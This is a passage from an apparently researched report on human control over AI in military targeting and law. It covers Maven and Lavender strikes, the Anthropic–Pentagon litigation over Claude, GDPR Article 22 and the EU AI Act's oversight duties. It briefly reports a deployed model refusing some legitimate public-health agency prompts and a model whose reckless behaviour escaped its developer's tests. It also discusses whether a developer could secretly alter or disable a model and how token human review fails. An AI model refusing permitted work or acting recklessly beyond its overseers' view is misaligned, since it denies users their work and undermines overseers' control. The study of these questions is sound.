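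A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 shows more directly how a nomination can lead to an attack. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm and later said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it. The commander could have decided not to attack, but would not have faced that decision without the detection.

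The military first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq. It later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. If the Pentagon released such information for every strike, researchers could compare attacks that used AI with similar attacks that did not.

### Control before the final approval

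On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The commission, a body of the House of Representatives, also put Abraham's article on Lavender into its record.

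Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in the journal International Law Studies, explains why the final approval may achieve so little. It describes control over an autonomous weapon as a series of human judgments by designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and decide what the operator will see on the screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can limit it to one area, one kind of target or a set period. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and can end an attack, but in some ways they have the least control of the three. They may be tired or overloaded, or the weapon may be too fast for them.

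The series recommends putting more judgment into the earlier stages. Lawyers should take part from the start of design, because a choice about training data can determine whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Commanders need to know when a system is likely to fail, but they do not need to know how to program, just as they do not need to know the physics of a bullet.

The account concerns autonomous weapons, while Maven recommends targets for people to approve. The account still fits Minab fairly well, but it has one important gap. The people who maintained the intelligence database and the officials who cut the civilian-harm staff affected whether anyone would notice the school, but they were not designers, commanders or operators. With a longer list of responsible people, each of them can assume that someone else has done the checking. The tracing condition guards against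 this because it requires at least one person to both understand the system and answer for it.

Hill and Gerras, in an article probably from 2024, agree that the operator's control is often weak but reach a more radical conclusion. They question the common assumption that people working with AI will outperform either alone. They argue that in a war with thousands of sensors and drones, decisions will arrive faster than people can make them. A queue will form, each delay will make the next decision more out of date, and people will look for ways to clear the queue.

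Operators may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each one contains, or accept whatever the AI proposes, as the Lavender officer did. They may also change the settings without permission, for example so that the software handles more decisions by itself. In each case the military can still claim to have a human in the loop, although the machine makes most of the decisions. Hill and Gerras consider it probably inevitable that armed forces will develop and use AI that makes lethal decisions without human intervention. They add that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person who relies on AI for support.

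Their argument is strongest where the enemy sets the pace. A ship under attack by a hundred drones cannot wait for an officer to consider each one. But the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose when to begin the war and how many targets to strike on the first day. Its commanders could have removed the bottleneck by striking fewer targets or assigning more people to check them. In Gaza, too, the queue of 36,000 names came from a list the army itself had generated.

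Removing human approval would not have corrected the record on the school either. An autonomous system with the same data would probably have chosen the same target, unless its designers had given it a way to detect the change. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation grants that AI processes information faster than any human team, but warns that trained systems behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training. The first Maven models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Later models are surely better, but the old figures are a reason to test a system in the conditions where it will be used before giving it more autonomy.

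Commanders can reduce rushed decisions without giving up control. They can decide in advance that a defensive system may fire by itself at incoming drones within a certain area, and leave attacks on buildings to people who have time to check them. This approach allows for Hill and Gerras's point about speed and applies the remedy in the International Law Studies series.

### Rules and promises on human control

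The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows a commander to authorise a defensive system once and let it select its own targets, and it makes it difficult to establish that anyone has broken the rule. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, summed up the policy in 2023 by saying "There is always a human responsible for the use of force". This promises that someone will answer for an attack, but a person can be formally responsible without having the time or information to prevent it.

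The directive is also easy to change. Defense Department directives "can be reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without approval from Congress, the expert Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members from both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens the requirement because oversight alone would satisfy it, and oversight can take place after an attack.

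The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, which would be better than looking at the same screen again. But the old record on the Minab school came from human intelligence work, and it would have confirmed the target for a commander who consulted it. The second source would also have to be recent and independent, such as a new satellite photograph.

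International talks deal mainly with autonomous weapons, defined as systems that both select and strike a target. States have discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single government can block progress. As of 18 November 2026, they were deciding whether to open negotiations on a treaty. A treaty using this definition would not cover Maven, which selects targets for other weapons to strike, even if commanders approved everything it recommended.

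The United States and China made broader statements that month, after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That promise would allow the practice the Lavender officers described, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target is involved in the decision. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

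## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who controls a model after delivery

A promise that humans will control military AI leaves open which humans. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. It later dropped most of that claim and argued that Anthropic's real power was in training the next version.

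### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which means using fully autonomous weapons to kill.

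For a time the Pentagon accepted these exclusions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

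The rest of the sequence comes from Lin's order and two case histories by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse: *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* on the San Francisco case and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on the Washington case.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
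| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the designation and notifies Anthropic |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin issues an injunction that blocks the orders and the designation in the San Francisco case |
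| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. No American company had received one before. Hegseth's announcement went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

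The government did not act as if it really feared sabotage. On 24 February Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here". The threats may have been a bargaining tactic, in which case they were poor evidence that the model was dangerous.

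### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

Michael had written the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole justification. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified under oath that the company had no remote access to the Pentagon's deployment of Claude and could not shut it off or install an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and help. Claude ran on an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks. At a hearing in March, the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. It also conceded that it had no evidence of updates made without the government's consent, although it said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals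 skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

A Claude model does not change after delivery. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model and deliver it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model's security and its responses to realistic prompts, and the model goes into use only if it is approved. Anthropic answers questions during the tests but does not supervise them. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

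The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version before delivery. This is a better argument, because training does affect what users can do later. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign of malice. Even so, a choice the company had made in advance blocked some of a government user's requests without anyone at Anthropic intervening at the time.

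The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that often refused ordinary military work. They are less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as the recklessness that Anthropic's own tests missed in Mythos 5. But this is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Signing an "all lawful uses" contract would not have removed the danger either, since a company intent on sabotage could also sign one.

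### Four kinds of control

Anthropic and the Pentagon each held part of the control over Claude.

| Kind of control | Who held it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping behaviour in training | Anthropic | The Pentagon can test and reject each new version |
| Limiting use by contract | Both, because each had to agree to the terms | Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model |
| Operating the system | The Pentagon and its contractors | They have to work with the behaviour that training produced |
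| Withdrawing the system | The Pentagon | It had come to depend on Claude |

The contract gave Anthropic less power than either side's public statements suggested. The company had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions, so they depended on military staff respecting them. It would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

A supplier that cannot observe how customers use its model has to ask them, but the government treated one such question from Anthropic as a sign of hostility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode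 was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

Only the Pentagon could switch off the copies of Claude it was running. Anthropic could decline to supply new versions, but it could not recall an old one the way a developer can withdraw a model from its own public service. Withdrawing Claude was also harder for the Pentagon than it appeared. Several civilian agencies blocked access within days of Trump's order, but the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days. In August it still intended to finish by 30 September, Outlook Business reported.

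Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. The war with Iran began the day after both men announced their orders, and the military reportedly relied heavily on Claude during the fighting. Collingridge's dilemma applies here to the customer, because the Pentagon could have changed supplier easily before it built Claude into its operations.

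### What the courts decided

Lin and the Washington court applied different laws. The law in Lin's case concerned the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. She held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

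The Washington case concerned a broader law from 2018. The majority read it to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to perform its function. The judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. They also gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

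Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She believed Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

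The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two rulings are largely compatible. They conflict over the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the majority attributed the exclusion in its case to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a supplier should have a say in how the military uses it.

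Henderson's worry about other suppliers is justified. Every AI company that trains new versions can change how they behave, so only the refusal distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors. Under the majority's reading, a supplier may therefore be safe from exclusion only while it agrees with the Pentagon about the terms.

Both cases remain open. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was pending in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

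### The case for government authority

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. If suppliers may exclude uses that the law permits, the limits on military action will partly depend on which company won a contract, and may change when that company's management changes. Commanders using several models would have to keep track of several sets of company rules.

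Soldiers also need tools that work when they expect them to. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, when the court declined to suspend the designation, its judges were reluctant to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. They mentioned the Pentagon's reliance on regular updates from Anthropic, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

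Michael wrote in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Michael was describing an offer to relax that policy. Still, if an officer had to call a company during an attack, the person who answered would be making a military decision with little knowledge of the situation.

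Amodei accepts that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The remaining dispute is whether a company makes such a decision when it declines to sell its product for a particular use. The answer depends partly on timing. If a company refuses before the military adopts its system, the military can buy another, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Once operations depend on the system, a refusal may put people at risk. The elected government's authority over military use is therefore a good reason for it to avoid suppliers with unwanted terms, but it does not explain why a company making office software for the army should have to stop buying from Anthropic.

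### The case for a developer's right to refuse

Anthropic based its refusal largely on what it knew about Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

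A model can be bad at a task that the law allows. Legislators can permit autonomous weapons, as Directive 3000.09 already does in some circumstances, but legal permission does not make a model better at telling a farmer from a soldier. The developer has seen how the model fails in training and testing, often before any customer has. A developer that supplies a model for a task it believes the model cannot do, and leaves the consequences to the commander, resembles the weapon programmers in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of tracing. Anthropic's last chance to prevent such a use was also to refuse before delivery, because it had no power over the model afterwards.

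The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic has test results that bear on whether Claude can choose targets safely, but it has no special authority on whether surveillance law is out of date, which is mainly a legal and political question. Even on weapons, the Pentagon can run its own tests and may know more about the conditions of use. A refusal based on unreliability should end once the model is reliable enough, so the developer ought to state in advance what evidence would change its mind.

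Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. It told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company, an argument based on values rather than test results. The appeals judges noted in April that the refusal had brought it favourable publicity and app downloads. But Anthropic also feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it probably did not want a veto over military operations.

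### The case for legislation

Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither side should settle the limits in a contract. She attributes the dispute to gaps in the laws governing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which companies have tried to fill with usage policies. These policies bind only the customers who accept them, and the parties can renegotiate them in private.

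OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which they were completing as Hegseth acted against Anthropic, illustrates her concern. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes but reportedly obtained restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, a rule that its models run only in the cloud, and positions inside the Pentagon for its own security-cleared engineers. The contract is not public, but if the reports are right, OpenAI may have more insight into how the military uses its models than Anthropic ever had, despite accepting the Pentagon's wording. Rosen points out that neither company's agreement rules out mass surveillance of foreigners.

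A statute would apply to every supplier, and Congress would have to debate it in public. A new defence secretary could not revise it alone. But legislation is slow, and Rosen observes that even the Pentagon's internal directives take too long to update. Congress might also permit the uses that Anthropic refuses to support, in which case the company would still have to decide whether to sell.

One proposal in Congress addresses that last problem. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by late July the defence bill for the following year included a provision to stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. This would protect a supplier's right to refuse and leave the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. It would not determine which uses are acceptable or help the Pentagon judge whether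 a willing supplier's model is fit for the task. That judgment would require independent tests and access to the developer's own results.

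## Laws that require human oversight: court rulings and the EU AI Act

European law already requires human involvement in some automated decisions, and courts have had to decide when that involvement is real. The EU AI Act adds duties that apply from a system's design to its recall. Most of its rules for high-risk systems take effect only in December 2027 or later. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a European version of Maven.

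### How courts recognise token review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or ending their job can qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

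The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines in 2017. They wrote that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, and Uber said staff in Kraków then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted that account in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had also had no chance to give their side before they lost access to work.

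Putting the burden of proof on Uber mattered because drivers can't see what happens in a review office. A rule that made them prove the review wasn't meaningful would have been nearly useless to them. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber owed its drivers meaningful human involvement even though it had built the system itself, because Article 22 does not divide duties between developers and deployers as the AI Act does.

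Under the ruling, a company with a similar system could still win if it had better records. Its override rate alone would prove little, because even careful reviewers will seldom override a system that is usually right. A court would learn more from how reviewers handle the system's wrong recommendations.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and pointed out that its customers make the lending decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know SCHUFA's method.

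The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22, and the woman would have had nobody to ask for the reasons. The judgment therefore places legal responsibility earlier, with the organisation whose calculation largely determines the result.

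The Court did not define how strong the reliance must be, which makes intermediate cases such as the Dutch childcare model difficult. Officials never saw the score and often left the benefit unchanged or raised it, so it would be hard to argue that the score decided the outcome. But the score largely determined which new claimants went without money while they waited months for a check. A court might well treat that delay as a significant effect in its own right.

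The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation for such cases. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it acted alone and organise oversight accordingly. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this situation and gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS offers the recommendation as practical advice and expressly avoids interpreting the law.

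### The British committee's proposals

Some organisations don't realise that they have automated a decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding suggests that a ban on "solely automated" decisions can fail without anyone trying to evade it.

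Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need time and permission to act on that view. This addition is important because independence alone would not have helped the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target much.

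The committee also objects to powerful developers passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. Palantir's position after Minab, that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, shows how a developer can limit its own responsibility. The committee proposes a dedicated AI bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain. As Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and an independent regulator could take systems off the market. The bill would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control.

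Prior approval would let a public body block a system at the release stage, when withholding it is still fairly easy. It would also delay useful systems, and the regulator would need staff who can judge them. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee's 20 recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond. The government had told Parliament in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but more than two years later no bill had appeared.

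### The AI Act from design to release

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include tools that score exams, sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, and AI components that a product's safety depends on. A tool that recommends whom a university should admit would count as high-risk, and a model like the Dutch one most likely would too. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

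Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system before release against metrics it chose in advance. Article 11 requires the developer to complete the technical documentation, including an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, before the system goes on the market.

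These two duties come closest to addressing the decisions that mattered most in the Dutch case. A developer who had to document every indicator and its purpose would have had to justify "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" in writing in 2013. But the rule for recovering money was part of benefits law and office practice, so a risk assessment confined to the software could easily have missed the step that turned a €50 shortfall into a debt of €9,600.

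Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. Deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is short for decisions whose effects emerge slowly. Dutch parents were still trying to find out years later why officials had checked them. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months would have had none left to show them, unless another law required longer storage.

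### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements", so the drafters meant it to supplement sound design. Putting design first is right if the aim is fewer errors, since better design can remove errors before they reach a reviewer.

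The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and to halt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers flexibility but leaves room for legal dispute.

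Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 best meets causal power and epistemic access. It addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias, and it does not address the overseer's intentions. A personnel manager under pressure to fill posts could have every control the article requires and still have a motive not to intervene.

The duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the duty falls mainly on developers, although the design of the work and its setting also cause the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but only the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles. A regulator would have trouble establishing whether a reviewer was "aware" of the bias, and awareness may not prevent it. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would provide better evidence.

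Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 40% of false matches and they err independently, both will miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so the pair will catch 64%. The gain will be smaller if both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to someone being arrested or refused entry.

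### Duties after a system goes into use

What a reviewer can achieve depends largely on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists, among the deployer's duties, assigning oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides, since an adviser who may not override lacks authority in any ordinary sense.

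Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time for each case. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A deployer that gives trained and authorised staff 20 seconds per case could therefore argue that it complies. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to do the job. Article 26 does set qualifications for overseers, so the complaint is stronger about how to do the job than about who does it.

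Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the national authority without undue delay. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime. These duties could catch failures that individual reviewers miss. A decline like the one in the heart-sound trial should be easier to see in the pooled results of many hospitals, if they send the developer their data.

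The last step is to correct a system or remove it. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to believe its system breaks the rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 20*). If the developer doesn't act, Article 79 lets national authorities investigate systems that present a risk, order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and restrict the system themselves if the order is not followed. This is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, and a public body can exercise it without the developer's agreement. These powers will achieve less against a model whose weights are already public. Retiring a system safely also requires a plan for the work that depended on it.

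### Which duties apply now

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable.

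| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of those that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans that the 2026 amendment added |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement |
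| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, a company that screens job applicants with AI in the EU must obey Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet Articles 9, 11, 12, 14 or 26 of the AI Act. The developer's duty to correct or recall a high-risk system starts on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The chapter containing Articles 72 and 79 began to apply in August, but authorities can make little use of it for high-risk systems so far, because most of the duties they might enforce have not started.

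One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The Act states its requirements broadly, and a developer that follows an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on how developers should manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

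The standard for oversight is hard to write, and not only because committees are slow. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A standard could require a checklist, which is easy to audit, but a token review might pass if it is well documented. It could instead require a trial in which real reviewers face known errors. That would be closer to Article 14's purpose, but a result from one hospital might not hold in another with half the staff.

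The delay also has critics who think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Developers need to know what they must build, and enforcing vague duties before the standards exist would have been hard on small companies. But for another year or more, these systems will make decisions about people who lack the protection the Act was supposed to give them by now.

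### Green's objection to oversight rules

In his 2022 review of 41 human oversight policies, Ben Green also argues against relying on them. According to Crick's summary, Green argues that such policies assume people can do a task that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems.

His argument is that oversight rules are weak safeguards and that the reassurance they provide can also do harm. An agency that could not defend an error-prone system on its merits may be able to adopt it by promising that an official will check every case. When the system then fails, the official is the obvious person to blame. Legislators would then have helped create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

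Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach. The burden of proof would shift to the agency, so critics would no longer have to wait for harm and then prove that the human overseers had been ineffective.

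The Dutch case gives mixed support to the proposal. A demand for evidence in 2013 might have revealed the nationality indicator and shown that officials would not know why a claim had been selected. Democratic approval might have achieved less, because Parliament might simply have approved the model so soon after the Bulgarian fraud. This kind of review also takes time, and an agency could have to follow the same procedure for a harmless scheduling tool unless the rules distinguished between degrees of risk.

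The AI Act partly matches Green's position. It requires tests and documentation before release, and Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them, including how they will carry out human oversight. But most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, and no elected body has to approve an individual system. The Act also does not expressly require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors, although a demanding reading of "effectively overseen" could require this. Most of its duties protect against badly made systems, while Green wants agencies to ask first whether they should use an algorithm for the decision at all.

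### Institutional checks and human relationships

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that overseers are unreliable but would keep them and design institutions with that in mind. In a 2024 article he argues for "institutionalised distrust", an idea he takes from democratic government. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions, rather than relying on voters to find perfect politicians. Similarly, an organisation could appoint overseers for fixed periods, have several people decide together, and require reasons that outsiders can examine. Crick describes the argument as shifting attention from the individual reviewer to the competence, information and incentives that surround the reviewer.

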